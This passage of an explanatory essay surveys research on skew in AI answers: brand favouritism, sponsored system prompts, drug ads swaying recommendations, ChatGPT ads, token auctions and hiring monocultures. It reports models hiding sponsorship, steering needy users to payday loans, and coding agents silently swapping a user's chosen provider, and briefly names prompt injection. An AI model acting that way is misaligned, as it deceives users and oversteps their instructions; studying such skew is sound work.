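A lean is not always a fault, since matching survey shares on questions of fact would mean telling some users false things. Even for opinions, survey shares are a disputed target. Hall similarly notes about the study of perceived slant that readers may find a wrong answer neutral or a correct one biased.

Some audits count inaccurate and one-sided answers together. The company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news and found that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Nearly 36% contained a factual error. Because the 90% figure combines several faults, it doesn't show how many answers were accurate but one-sided.

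Accuracy can't justify every political lean, however. People who agree on all the facts about the death penalty may still disagree about whether to keep it. Users of one of Alibaba's models got the answer that abolition "promotes fairness", with no mention of victims' families or whether executions deter crime. That answer could be entirely true and still favour one side. In the Dutch test, accurate answers would have been more varied, because the correct answer for a voter who agreed with the CDA was that party.

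Hall and colleagues also told the models to be neutral. Readers found the resulting answers less biased and better, and said they trusted them more. On the death penalty, one of Google's models gave strong arguments on both sides and noted that American states remain divided. But Hall warns that neutrality can reinforce the status quo. If a town official asks whether to adopt a new policy and hears that there are good arguments on both sides, the answer gives the official no reason to change anything, so the existing policy is likely to stay.

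## Which products and suppliers are recommended most?

Established suppliers benefit when a model advises people to keep what they have. They often benefit when people ask what to buy, too, because models tend to name well-known brands. When a model must pick one of several products that otherwise look the same, it almost always picks the well-known brand. This advantage is much weaker when a rival is visibly better or when the model answers with a list.

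### One known brand among nine invented ones

In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) tested how much a familiar brand name affects a model's recommendations. They showed three models ten skincare products, one from a real brand such as CeraVe and nine from invented brands. All ten had the same ingredients, price, rating and number of reviews. The model had to recommend one to a 25-year-old programmer with oily skin. The models chose the real brand in all 670 valid trials, compared with about 10% expected if names made no difference.

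Those trials repeated 24 combinations of model, language and product type, so they are weaker evidence than 670 separate questions would be. Each product also had its own brief neutral description, so the name was not the only difference. But differences in wording can hardly explain why the real brand won every time across four product types. It also won all 213 valid trials when the products were USB cables or batteries.

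The preference for real brands shrank quickly when the invented brand offered something better. In the next test, a model chose between a real product and an invented one, which Chu and Hou improved in steps. The table shows how often the model chose the invented product.

| What was better | No advantage | Smallest advantage tested | Largest advantage tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 6% | 64% | 75% |
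| Price | 4% | 67% | 82% |
| Number of reviews | 4% | 80% | 89% |
| Ingredients | 4% | 77% | 77% |

Chu and Hou drew a straight line between the values in the first two columns to estimate that an unknown brand needs a price about 7% lower, or a rating 0.075 stars higher, to be recommended half the time. They did not test advantages that small, so the true thresholds could differ somewhat. If the price estimate is roughly right, a buyer who follows the model will sometimes pay a few per cent more for a well-known brand name.

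The models behind these averages differed widely. With the smallest rating advantage, the invented brand won 92% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 83% with Gemini 3 Flash, but only 22% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Larger rating advantages raised Claude's figure to no more than about 43%. A new company with slightly higher ratings would therefore do much better among users of GPT-4o-mini or Gemini 3 Flash than among users of Claude Sonnet 4.6.

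Chu and Hou call the known brand's position fragile, partly because brand explained only 1.2% of the variation in how models ranked products, while price, rating and reviews explained 82.4%. These percentages depend on how much the tested products differed. The test included plainly good and plainly bad products, and a brand name can't matter much when one product is obviously worse. Among products of middling quality, the real brand had an average rank of 1.5 out of ten, compared with 5.6 for the invented brands. Many online shops are closer to this case, with dozens of products at similar prices and ratings.

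A model might also avoid any unfamiliar name, rather than favour CeraVe in particular. Chu and Hou argue against this on the grounds that small advantages were enough to overcome the preference, but a mild bias against unfamiliar names would be just as easy to overcome. The result therefore applies best to new companies that are missing from the training text, and less well to a choice between a famous brand and a fairly well-known one.

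### Fifty real brands in February and September

A larger audit, *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (Żatuchin, 2026), used real brands and open questions and found much less inequality. It covered 50 companies, ten in each of five industries. Żatuchin put 250 questions, such as which customer database suits an estate agent, to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's sonar-pro. Each system answered each question five times in February 2026 and five times in September. He then calculated inclusion rates, the share of repeated answers to a question that name a given brand.

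He measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all brands have the same average inclusion rate. With ten brands, it can reach 0.9, when one brand appears in every answer and the others never do. The mean over the five industries was 0.30. The table gives the February results.

| Industry | Most-named brand | Its average inclusion rate | Gini | Questions where some brand reached 80% |
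|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | Deloitte | 75% | 0.23 | 94% |
| Business software | HubSpot | 40% | 0.19 | 90% |
| Online retail | Amazon | 54% | 0.42 | 80% |
| Financial technology | Stripe | 55% | 0.34 | 80% |
| Health technology | Epic Systems | 40% | 0.33 | 64% |

Recommendations look far more concentrated in the last column than in the Gini figures. For 204 of the 250 questions, at least one brand appeared in 80% or more of the answers. For 137 of those 204, two or more brands did, so a high inclusion rate doesn't mean that a brand was the only one named.

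Both patterns can hold because a brand tends to appear almost always for some questions and never for others. Of the 2,500 pairings of a brand with a question in its industry, 57% had an inclusion rate of zero and 19% had one of at least 80%. If a model always names five of ten brands in reply to one question and the other five in reply to a second, every brand has an average inclusion rate of 50% and the Gini is 0, although the answers to each question never vary. A company can therefore be missing from the answers to the one question its customers ask, even when the Gini is low.

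The skew towards the same brands also persisted from February to September. Brands' average inclusion rates stayed in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.994, and all five industry leaders kept their lead.

Żatuchin is affiliated with Rankfor.AI, which develops tools for tracking brands in AI answers, and he states that it had no influence on the study. The company gains if brands believe that their place in AI answers matters. But the paper also warns marketing teams that an audit like this can't tell them what to do about a low number, which is unlikely to help sell such tools.

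Counting errors are a more concrete reason for caution. An earlier version of the study searched for the letters "ey" to find the accounting firm EY, which also counted words such as "they" and "journey". Correcting this cut EY's count from 2,912 answers to 437 and moved it from first place in consulting to sixth. Language models checked samples of the corrected counts, and Żatuchin's own check was still pending. In addition, 55 of the questions name one of the 50 brands, which makes high inclusion rates easier to reach. Leaving out the questions that compare brands raises the mean Gini only to 0.33.

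### One pick or a list

The skincare experiment counted a single recommendation, while the audit gave full credit to every brand that an answer named. This difference can change the Gini even when the answers are the same. Suppose a model always lists the same five of ten brands in the same order. By inclusion rates, five brands have 100% and the other five have 0%, so the Gini is 0.5. If we count only first places, one brand gets all the credit and the Gini is 0.9.

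In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for up to five brands in each of five categories, repeating each request 40 times with web search turned off. For cordless drills, DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi appeared in every list, and DeWalt consistently ranked highest. An audit that counted only how often each brand appeared would rate the five equal, even though a shopper who took the first suggestion would nearly always buy a DeWalt.

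Żatuchin's own data support this. In consulting, McKinsey's average inclusion rate was 1.2 times PwC's (73% against 62%), but when he gave a brand full credit for first place, half for second, a third for third and so on, McKinsey's score was three times PwC's. So the format of the answer explains a good part of the gap between the two studies. The invented rivals in the skincare test probably explain some of the rest, since Deloitte and PwC, unlike those rivals, appear in a model's training data.

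A model asked for a single pick doesn't always name the same brand, though. *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (Żatuchin, 2026), a smaller study of business software, found that ChatGPT's top recommendation changed at least once in six identical runs for four of six questions. That is still compatible with a strong skew, because a product that is the top pick 80% of the time would lose first place at least once in about three out of four sets of six runs.

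This difference matters more as people let shopping agents buy for them. Someone who reads a list of five products can pick the fourth, but an agent that buys one item will pick the top-ranked product even if its lead is small. DeWalt would gain from that change, and Ryobi, which appears in every list, would lose the most.

Large, established brands can still be left off the lists. In the study by Malthouse and colleagues, Craftsman and Black+Decker never appeared among the drills, and L.L.Bean and Eddie Bauer never appeared among the hiking jackets.

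The models could recommend these brands. When the prompts described realistic shoppers, such as a hobbyist who builds things at weekends, Craftsman appeared in 35% of the lists and L.L.Bean in 5%. When the prompts borrowed phrases from the brands' own marketing, the figures rose to 81% and 89%. Few shoppers use such phrases, so most would not be shown an L.L.Bean jacket, even though the models could have suggested one.

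### Drugs with the same active ingredient

Medicines are a real example of products that are close substitutes. JST's *AIモデルによる薬剤推奨は特定製品に集中* (2026), a press release from the Japan Science and Technology Agency, describes an October 2026 *Nature Health* study of about 880,000 drug recommendations. The researchers tested a medical model, MedGemma, and four general-purpose ones: Llama 4, Gemini 3.1 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Wanjek's *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (2026) reports that they wrote more than 177,000 fictional patient cases. Each case specified a disease and an active ingredient, so the model only had to choose among products containing that ingredient.

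Each ingredient had an average of 5.5 approved products, but a single product received an average of 97.5% of the first choices. That product was largely the same across models. The result is close to that of the skincare test, where one option received every first choice, and here all the competing products were real.

The drugs recommended most often were usually original brand-name products rather than cheaper generic versions. They also tended to rank high in Google searches and have their own Wikipedia pages. Pace (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale e farmaci, i chatbot consigliano quelli più costosi*, adds that the models often left out the drugs that doctors prescribe most and those approved most recently. The models also wrongly recommended some products that were no longer on sale.

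The preference for brands may come partly from how drugs are named. Many generics are sold under the name of the active ingredient, which the prompt had already given, so a model asked to name a product may treat the question as a request for a brand name. Even if that explains the skew, a patient who followed the advice would still pay more.

The researchers also simulated how costs would change if the models' choices replaced the real mix of products. According to Wanjek, pharmacies' annual spending on the prescriptions in the analysis would rise by $55.6 million, which he describes as roughly eleven times the original total. This implies an original total of only about $5 million, a small part of American drug spending. We can't apply the same multiple to the rest because the price gap between brands and generics may be different there.

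The simulation also assumes that everyone follows the models' first choice. In practice, an American pharmacist can often substitute a generic, and an insurer may refuse to pay for the brand, so the $55.6 million is better read as the cost of following every recommendation than as a forecast.

Telling the models to prefer cheaper or generic products shifted their choices somewhat, but the recommendations stayed concentrated on a few products. When models favor original brands by default, the makers of those brands gain sales that generic makers lose, and patients, insurers and governments pay more for the same active ingredient.

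### The language of the question

Żatuchin's software study also tested whether the user's language changes which suppliers appear. In August 2026 he asked ChatGPT, without logging in, for accounting software for freelancers. He used internet connections in four cities and asked six times in each language. The table shows the suppliers that appeared most often.

| Connection | Asked in English | Asked in the country's language |
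|---|---|---|
| Berlin | FreshBooks and Wave in all 6 answers; Lexware and sevdesk in 3 | Lexware, sevdesk and Papierkram in all 6; no global brand |
| Oslo | FreshBooks, QuickBooks and Wave in all 6; Fiken in 1 | Fiken, Tripletex and Conta in all 6; no global brand |
| Istanbul | FreshBooks, QuickBooks and Xero in all 6; no Turkish brand | Paraşüt and Logo in all 6; no global brand |
| Tallinn | FreshBooks, QuickBooks and Wave in all 6; no Estonian brand | Merit Aktiva in all 6; Xero in 1 |

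Six answers per cell is a small sample, but a switch from none to all six is too large to attribute to chance. The location of the connection had a separate effect. A question in Turkish from Berlin got an answer in Turkish that mostly recommended German software. When the question was in Russian from Tallinn, four of the six answers mentioned Estonian suppliers and all six mentioned global ones.

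An English-speaking freelancer in Tallinn may be poorly served, because accounting software has to handle Estonian tax rules. Two of the six English answers mentioned that the user was in Estonia and that local rules favoured a local system, but then listed five global products and no Estonian one. American and other global suppliers gain these customers, and Merit Aktiva loses them even though its product has not changed.

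The effect did not appear for project management software. ChatGPT named ClickUp, Asana and similar global products in every language, never a domestic one, although Germany and Estonia have their own suppliers. Żatuchin suggests that language matters where national regulation shapes the product, as it does in accounting. He had expected language to matter wherever domestic suppliers exist, and turned to regulation only after the results contradicted this. Because the comparison covers two kinds of software, the new explanation is a reasonable guess that still needs testing.

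Żatuchin cites a 2024 study by Kamruzzaman and colleagues in which models changed their brand recommendations depending on the buyer's assumed income. A poorer user might then see only cheaper brands, which could be helpful or could hide a product worth saving for. In the drug study, however, one product received nearly all the first choices even though the fictional patients differed in social and economic background.

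### Makers' own products and the choices of coding agents

The companies that build models also sell cloud services, software and other AI products, so some recommendations involve a choice between the model maker's products and those of its competitors. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, a review of commercial influence on AI answers, summarises one study of how models rank AI products, which found that products affiliated with a model's owner ranked about 0.2 places higher than their benchmark results justified.

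An average gain of 0.2 places equals moving up one place in one of every five rankings. If every move were from second place to first, the owner's product would become the top pick in an extra 20% of answers, but hardly anyone would notice moves from ninth to eighth. The figure also depends on using benchmarks to judge merit, though a product could deserve a higher place for its price or ease of use.

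The review reports a similar preference in hiring, where systems favoured options associated with their own provider. A model could acquire this preference from text about its maker in the training data, so these findings don't show that a company told its model to promote the company. The effect on competitors would be the same in either case.

Coding agents also choose suppliers, often without the user thinking of it as a purchase. A program that stores files or sends email usually depends on some company's paid service, and the model that writes the code has to pick one. The same review cites a study of seven models, which found that they systematically preferred certain providers and sometimes replaced the service a user had specified without telling the user.

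Silently replacing a developer's provider is worse for the user than skewing a list of recommendations. A shopper can see that a chatbot has suggested a DeWalt tool and ask about Ryobi, but a developer may not notice the switch until a bill arrives. Moving a finished program to another provider also takes work, so one switch can bring the favoured provider years of income.

The review found only two consumer health studies that examined commercial structure or repeated brand selection, and neither showed systematic commercial steering. The drug results fit that finding, since a preference for famous brands can arise without sponsorship.

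### Where the preferences come from

With web search off, a model can draw only on its training, so the omissions that Malthouse and colleagues found must come from there. They compared each brand's prominence in the lists with several measures of fame. Google search interest predicted prominence best, followed by the volume of online conversation. Advertising spending added almost nothing to the prediction once they accounted for the other measures.

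A survey-based measure of how readily shoppers think of a brand was also a poor predictor of the models' recommendations. Disney's cruise line scored much higher than Viking, but the models recommended Viking prominently and Disney almost never. For drills and jackets, they leaned towards premium brands over mass-market ones. So "fame" here means something like being searched for and discussed online, not being a household name. Even this kind of fame is only correlated with recommendations, and a good product could attract both searches and recommendations.

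In Żatuchin's audit, larger companies tended to have higher inclusion rates, but the relationship was clear only in financial technology and business software. HubSpot led the software group, though its revenue was less than a tenth of Salesforce's. In every industry, recommendations were less concentrated than revenue, so a smaller brand can get more exposure from a chatbot than its sales would suggest. Part of this difference comes from the measure, because several brands can each have an inclusion rate of 100%, while revenue shares must add up to 100%.

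A brand's fame can also be useful information. Chu and Hou note that their experiment measured everything a model had learned about a brand, including endorsements and customer opinions, not just name recognition. A shopper who picks CeraVe over an unknown cream with the same rating may be acting sensibly. The drug results are harder to defend this way, because regulators had approved all the products and the active ingredient was the same.

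Retrieval, in which a system first searches for documents or products and then writes its answer from them, can remove a famous brand's advantage. Chu and Hou added a simple search step that ranked ten skincare products by how closely their text matched the shopper's request. The real brand ranked 8.5th on average. When no product had special marketing language and the model saw only the top five, the real brand was never among them, so it never won. When the model saw all ten, the real brand won every time. Commercial search systems are more elaborate and may well favor famous brands, so the experiment shows only that the search step can decide the outcome before the model compares any products.

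The brand audit provides weaker support for this. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which answered from memory, named the same top brand on 74% of questions. Each agreed with Perplexity, which searches the web, on about 64%. Perplexity's answers also changed more between February and September, though this may be due to a change in its search settings.

None of these product studies compared a model before and after preference tuning, so they can't separate the effect of tuning from that of the training text. Żatuchin suggests that tuning spreads recommendations across more names, because raters like answers that offer several plausible options, but the mathematics of preference tuning suggests that it concentrates them on fewer. Both could be true, since a tuned model may learn to give longer lists but put the same names on them every time.

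### From recommendations to sales

A higher inclusion rate is worth money only if people act on the recommendations. Żatuchin says that an audit of AI answers doesn't measure consumer outcomes. His comparison with revenue doesn't show that inclusion affects sales either, because Amazon and Deloitte were large long before people asked chatbots about them. The skincare experiment had no human shoppers, and the cost figure for drugs comes from a simulation in which every recommendation leads to a prescription.

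If people look up a brand after a chatbot mentions it, recommendations would raise search interest, and this would explain part of the correlation that Malthouse and colleagues found. To establish the effect on sales, researchers would need to change which brands shoppers see in the answers, ideally at random, and record what they buy.

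## How can advertisers and owners shift the odds?

Well-known brands get much of their advantage in chatbots' answers without paying for it. But advertisers and the companies that own the models can also change the answers on purpose, at several points from the training text to the moment a user asks a question.

| Point of influence | Who can act there | Whose answers change | When |
|---|---|---|---|
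| Training text | Developers, who select it, and anyone who publishes a lot online | Every user's | With the next model |
| Tuning | Developers | Every user's | With the next version |
| Hidden instructions | Developers and companies that build services on the model | Users of that service | At once |
| Retrieved pages | Website owners and search providers | People whose questions bring up the page | Once the search system has read the page |
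| Ads in the conversation | Advertisers and whoever sells them the space | People who get the ad | For that conversation |

Preference tuning amplifies small gaps in reward, so a developer could favour a product by changing the reward slightly. Suppose two products are equally likely to be recommended, and a developer adds 0.1 to the reward of every answer that recommends the first. The first product's share rises from 50% to 73% at β = 0.1, and to above 99.99% at β = 0.01. A few careless raters could cause the same skew by accident.

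### Instructions that users never see

A system prompt contains instructions that the model reads before the user's message, usually without the user seeing them. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated another team's experiment testing whether mentioning sponsors in the system prompt changes a model's recommendations. The prompt described a travel site sponsored by three airlines, which the researchers picked at random. The user wanted to fly to Mumbai, and the model could offer a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or an unsponsored one on a similar schedule for $500 to $700.

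Ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, ranging from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. The sponsors were random, so the fame of particular airlines can't explain the result. When the user had already chosen the cheaper flight, the models still brought up the sponsored one in 42% of replies, and 72% of those replies did not clearly disclose the sponsorship.

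Users could easily protect themselves by asking for a neutral comparison table first, which cut the sponsored flight's share to 1.0%. For two older OpenAI models, the share fell from 53.0% to zero. Much of the effect probably comes from seeing the two prices side by side, so a table may help less when products differ in ways that are harder to compare. It also helps only people who think to ask for one.

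In another test, the system prompt told the models to promote payday lenders, and the user described being short of money. The ten open-weight models mentioned a payday lender or loan in 958 of 1,000 replies. Maier and colleagues counted mentions by searching for names and phrases, so a warning against payday loans would also count. They put this error below 2% after reading 30 replies. That is too few to rule out an error of several per cent, but the rate would still be very high.

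The best-known case of instructions changing a chatbot's political answers involves Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. On 14 May 2025, Grok began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa when people on the social network X asked it about other things. xAI said the next day that someone, whom it did not name, had changed the system prompt without authorisation to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic, and that this broke company policy. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and monitor the answers around the clock.

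The New York Times reported in September 2025 that Grok had named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Elon Musk, Grok's owner, publicly called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and the next day's version named low birth rates. The two answers could differ by chance, but Musk's promise shows that he wanted a different one.

### A drug advertisement before the question

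An advertiser can shift the odds without any instruction from the model's owner if the model can read the ad. Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026. As Shryock (2026) reports in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, they gave 12 models 33 clinical cases written by physicians, with the case either alone in the prompt or just after a real, clearly labelled drug ad.

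*ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude*, by the physician Jeannot (2026), tested whether an ad changes which drug language models recommend. The ad described the product without asking the model to recommend it, and in the main experiment the model had to choose among four drugs. The models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the ad and 47.6% with it. If a million patients asked such questions, the advertised drugs would get about 126,000 extra recommendations.

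The average hides large differences between developers:

- All three Gemini models moved towards the advertised drug by more than 20 percentage points.
- OpenAI's models moved by 3 to 18 points.
- The three most advanced Claude models showed no clear net change.

In four combinations of model and case, the advertised drug's share of choices rose from 0% to 100%. Two of these involved dapagliflozin for heart failure. The differences between developers' models suggest that models don't have to follow the ad, although the experiment doesn't show which part of their training prevents it.

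The ads mostly shifted choices among treatments that were all clinically reasonable. They did not clearly increase recommendations for unsupported supplements or plainly inferior drugs. This limits the danger to any one patient but makes the effect hard to notice, because a doctor who checked each answer would find nothing wrong. The company that bought the ad gains recommendations that would otherwise have gone to other makers' equally suitable drugs.

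In a subset of free-text answers, only 29.9% mentioned the ad, ranging from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. Jeannot also reports that answers choosing the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the ad's arguments, compared with 19.4% for other answers. The models' expressed confidence did not change.

Omar's team recommends testing models with and without promotional content, telling users when a model's input includes an ad, and keeping ads apart from clinical advice. The team did not test these measures as safeguards. Its experiment used one ad and one question per conversation, and did not measure any effect on prescriptions or costs.

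### How ads work in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, for logged-in adults on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan. By 21 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, the ads were available in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. Google had put ads in its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results, on desktop computers in May 2025.

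OpenAI's *Testarea reclamelor în ChatGPT* (2026) promises that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". The company says that it always labels ads and separates them visually from the answer, and that advertisers can't see users' conversations. It chooses ads based on the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and reactions to ads. During the test, it ruled out ads near sensitive topics such as health and politics.

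In October OpenAI described how ChatGPT selects ads. One language model interprets the conversation and nominates ads, and the system holds an auction among advertisers (Osmundson, 2026, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*). A separate process writes the reply, so a fault in the ad service doesn't delay the answer (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System*).

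If the separation works as OpenAI describes, the drug experiment doesn't apply to ChatGPT's ads, because they are never in the prompt of the model that writes the answer. The experiment shows what could happen if they were.

The evidence that ads are kept separate from answers comes from OpenAI, and no independent audit appears to have tested it. In March 2026 the company reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. Those measures can't establish the separation, because users can't see a skew that appears only across many conversations. A proper test would put the same questions to similar accounts with and without ads, and compare how often the answers name each advertiser before and after its campaign begins.

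Such a test should run for months, because ad income could also affect answers through tuning. If a developer tuned a model on user behaviour and gave higher rewards to answers after which people clicked an ad, the model would learn to write answers that lead to clicks, even with no ad in the prompt. Separating the ad system from the model when it answers wouldn't prevent this. OpenAI says it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user, and nothing published suggests otherwise.

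Newer formats place ads at other points in the conversation. *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) describes a format that shows ads while the user waits for ChatGPT to finish processing a request. This doesn't change the wording of the answer. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced another format, which lets a user who clicks an ad talk to an agent that the advertiser sponsors. The user may then ask the agent for advice much as before, but the sponsor wants to make a sale.

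Ads can also help companies that a model's answers leave out. ChatGPT never named Merit Aktiva, an Estonian accounting program, to people who asked in English from Tallinn. Its maker could buy an ad beside the answer, but it would be paying for visibility that its better-known competitors get free.

### Bidding for the next word

ChatGPT's auction selects which ad appears from those that advertisers supply. Researchers have also designed auctions that determine the wording. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) proposes a token auction in which each advertiser provides a language model and a bid. The auction mixes the models' probabilities for the next token, draws one token from the mixture, and repeats this until the text is complete.

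Their example has two invented advertisers, Stingray Resort and Maui Airlines, sharing one ad for a holiday in Hawaii. With bids b₁ and b₂, the simplest rule is

probability of a word = λ × p₁ + (1 − λ) × p₂, where λ = b₁ ÷ (b₁ + b₂)

Suppose the resort bids 2 and the airline bids 1, so λ is 2/3. If the resort's model gives the word "resort" a probability of 0.8 and the airline's model gives it 0.1, the mixture gives it 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.1, or about 0.57. As the resort's bid rises relative to the airline's, the ad shifts from promoting mainly the airline to promoting both, and then to promoting mainly the resort.

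The payment rule adapts the second-price auction, in which the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. For example, the software might draw a random number between 0 and 1 and write "resort" if the number is below 0.57. The resort pays only if its bid changed the outcome, and then it pays the smallest bid that would have produced that word with the same random number.

| Random number | Word | What the resort pays |
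|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | "resort", even with a bid of zero | 0 |
| 0.45 | "resort", because of the bid | 1 |
| 0.55 | "resort", because of the bid | 1.8 |
| 0.80 | another word | 0 |

With a draw of 0.45, for instance, a bid of 1 would have given equal weights and a probability of exactly 0.45. Averaged over all possible draws, the resort pays about 0.30 for this word, well below its bid of 2.

Dütting and colleagues don't ask advertisers what each possible text is worth to them, because a language model only supplies an advertiser's preferred probabilities. If the model gives two words a 60–40 split, we can't tell whether the advertiser would rather have 50–50 or 80–20. The payment rule therefore requires that a higher bid always move the mixture's probabilities towards the advertiser's own. The weighted average above meets this requirement. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities would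 let either advertiser block a word by giving it zero probability, but it doesn't meet the requirement.

The calculation doesn't include the user's interest. If a cheaper hotel would suit the traveller better, neither bidder has a reason to mention it, and no model in the mixture would recommend it. This matters less in the setting Dütting and colleagues have in mind, where a page or chatbot reserves a space for commercial content. But they note that the same mechanism could merge models' outputs in other contexts. If a developer used it for the answer itself, the output distribution would depend directly on who paid.

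In a token auction, an advertiser might pay for the words "For the cheapest flights to Hawaii, book via" and then lose the bid for the next word, which would have been its name. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (2024) gives this example and proposes auctioning whole replies instead. The auction is designed to maximise the advertisers' expected rewards while keeping the reply close to what a reference model would have written.

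This resembles the objective of preference tuning, with advertisers in place of raters. Staying close to the reference model protects the user to some extent, because that model is very unlikely to write a useless reply. But if two hotels are equally likely under the reference model, staying close to it does little to prevent the final reply from being far more likely to name the hotel with more to gain.

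Other researchers are working on putting ads inside the answer. *PILA* (2026) describes a system for inserting them smoothly. In its example, a user asks how traditional Chinese medicine explains a liver condition, and the answer includes a passage promoting a liver supplement. *NaiAD* (2026) provides a scale for rating such ads, and its top score for effectiveness requires the ad to be "seamlessly integrated with the response content". An ad that scores well on this scale would break OpenAI's promise to keep ads visually separate. These are research systems, and they don't show that any major chatbot inserts ads this way.

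### Writing pages for chatbots to use

A company can also try to influence answers without paying the chatbot's owner. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means writing or editing web pages so that AI systems are more likely to use them. *Health AI Assistants*, a guide for drug companies by the consultancy Artefact, explains that these systems combine material from the open web into one answer, so a company can no longer aim for a position on a page of ten results.

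Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term "generative engine optimization" in *GEO*, a 2023 study. They edited web pages in several ways and measured each page's visibility, meaning how much of an AI search engine's answer came from it, with more weight given to text near the top. The best edits made pages look better supported and increased their visibility by up to about 40%. If an answer draws equally on five pages, a 40% gain raises one page's share of the text from 20% to 28% and lowers the other four by an average of two percentage points each.

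The study also tested the same kind of edit on every page at once. With one method, pages that ranked fifth in the search results more than doubled their visibility, and pages that ranked first lost about 30%. So GEO may help smaller sites compete with established ones. But the experiments used models that are now old. They also measured visibility in the answer's text, not recommendations or sales, and a page can supply a quarter of the text in an answer that recommends a competitor's product.

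Some generative engine optimization (GEO) also improves the answer, because a page with better evidence is more useful to the reader as well as to its owner. GEO does harm when the edits only make a page look authoritative, or when a site includes text meant to give the model orders, an attack known as prompt injection.

### Telling intent from accident

Counting answers seldom shows whether a skew is deliberate. If a famous brand gets 90% of the recommendations, its prominence in the training text could explain this just as well as a secret payment could. A skew towards a little-known brand that has just signed a deal with the model's owner would be much stronger evidence of intent, because it would be unlikely to happen by accident.

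A controlled comparison can show what changed a model's answers without showing whether the model's owner intended the change. In the drug experiment, the ads caused the shift, since nothing else in the prompts changed. The drug makers wrote the ads to sell more, but Google may not have wanted them to affect Gemini's answers. It may simply not have trained the model to ignore ads.

*DeepSeek for healthcare* (2026), which discusses models aligned with a state, argues that better data or algorithms can partly correct unintentional bias, but that deliberate manipulation may be extremely hard to identify and resolve. This is probably due more to the owner's motives than to the technology. A developer could use the same retraining to remove either kind of bias, but an owner who wanted the bias has no reason to remove it and may try to hide it.

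Direct evidence of intent comes from records such as instructions, contracts, reward rules, and owners' public statements. The Grok cases are unusually clear because xAI described the change to the system prompt and Musk announced in advance that he would fix an answer. Publishing system prompts, as xAI promised, would make similar changes easier to spot. But it wouldn't reveal an extra reward of 0.1 for one product during tuning, and unless the law requires disclosure, outsiders would have to infer such a reward from the answers.

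## What happens when many people use the same model?

A skew in a model's answers does more harm when people can't get a different answer elsewhere, whether a sponsor or an accident of training caused it. Researchers call it a monoculture when many people or institutions rely on the same model, so that their choices and errors coincide. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole harvest if every field holds the same crop.

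### Ten employers, one model

Suppose ten employers each use a model to screen applications, and each model wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants. If the errors are independent, a qualified person who applies to all ten has a 0.3¹⁰ chance, or about 6 in a million, of being rejected by all of them. If all ten use the same model, and it always gives the same verdict on the same person, the chance is 30%.

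Separate models that share a weakness can also shut out many people. Suppose 10% of qualified applicants have an unusual career history, and each model rejects these people 90% of the time and everyone else about 23% of the time. The overall rejection rate is still 30%.

| Arrangement | Each employer's error rate | Qualified applicants rejected by all ten, per million |
|---|---|---|
| Ten models, independent errors | 30% | 6 |
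| Ten models, one shared weakness | 30% | about 35,000 |
| One shared model | 30% | 300,000 |

No employer could tell these cases apart from its own records, because the middle column never changes.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a measure that distinguishes the shared weakness from the shared model. It divides the share of people who fail everywhere by the share expected if errors were independent. A value of 1 means that failures overlap no more than they would by chance. The shared weakness scores about 5,900 and the shared model about 51,000.

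They then tested whether sharing training data or a pretrained model causes the overlap. Small models trained on the same sample of credit or census records generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples, although their average accuracy was almost identical. Building on the same large pretrained model had mixed effects, and in the image tasks, models trained from scratch overlapped the most. A common supplier or base model is therefore a reason to measure the overlap, but isn't enough to predict its size.

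### Four million real applications

The best field evidence comes from hiring software that isn't a language model. Applicants played online games made by the company pymetrics, which used a separate algorithm for each position to judge from their play whether they suited it. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

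Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendations. Of those who applied to ten, 4% got none. The algorithms rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so if their decisions were independent, about 3% and 0.02% of these applicants, respectively, would have got none. Some positions were stricter than others, but rejections still overlapped more than chance would predict when the researchers used each position's actual rejection rate. One likely reason is that pymetrics stored applicants' game results and reused them for 330 days, so one bad session could count against someone many times.

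For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms. In that experiment, rejections coincided about as often as they would if each firm had decided independently. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier study covered only entry-level jobs and counted callbacks from employers.

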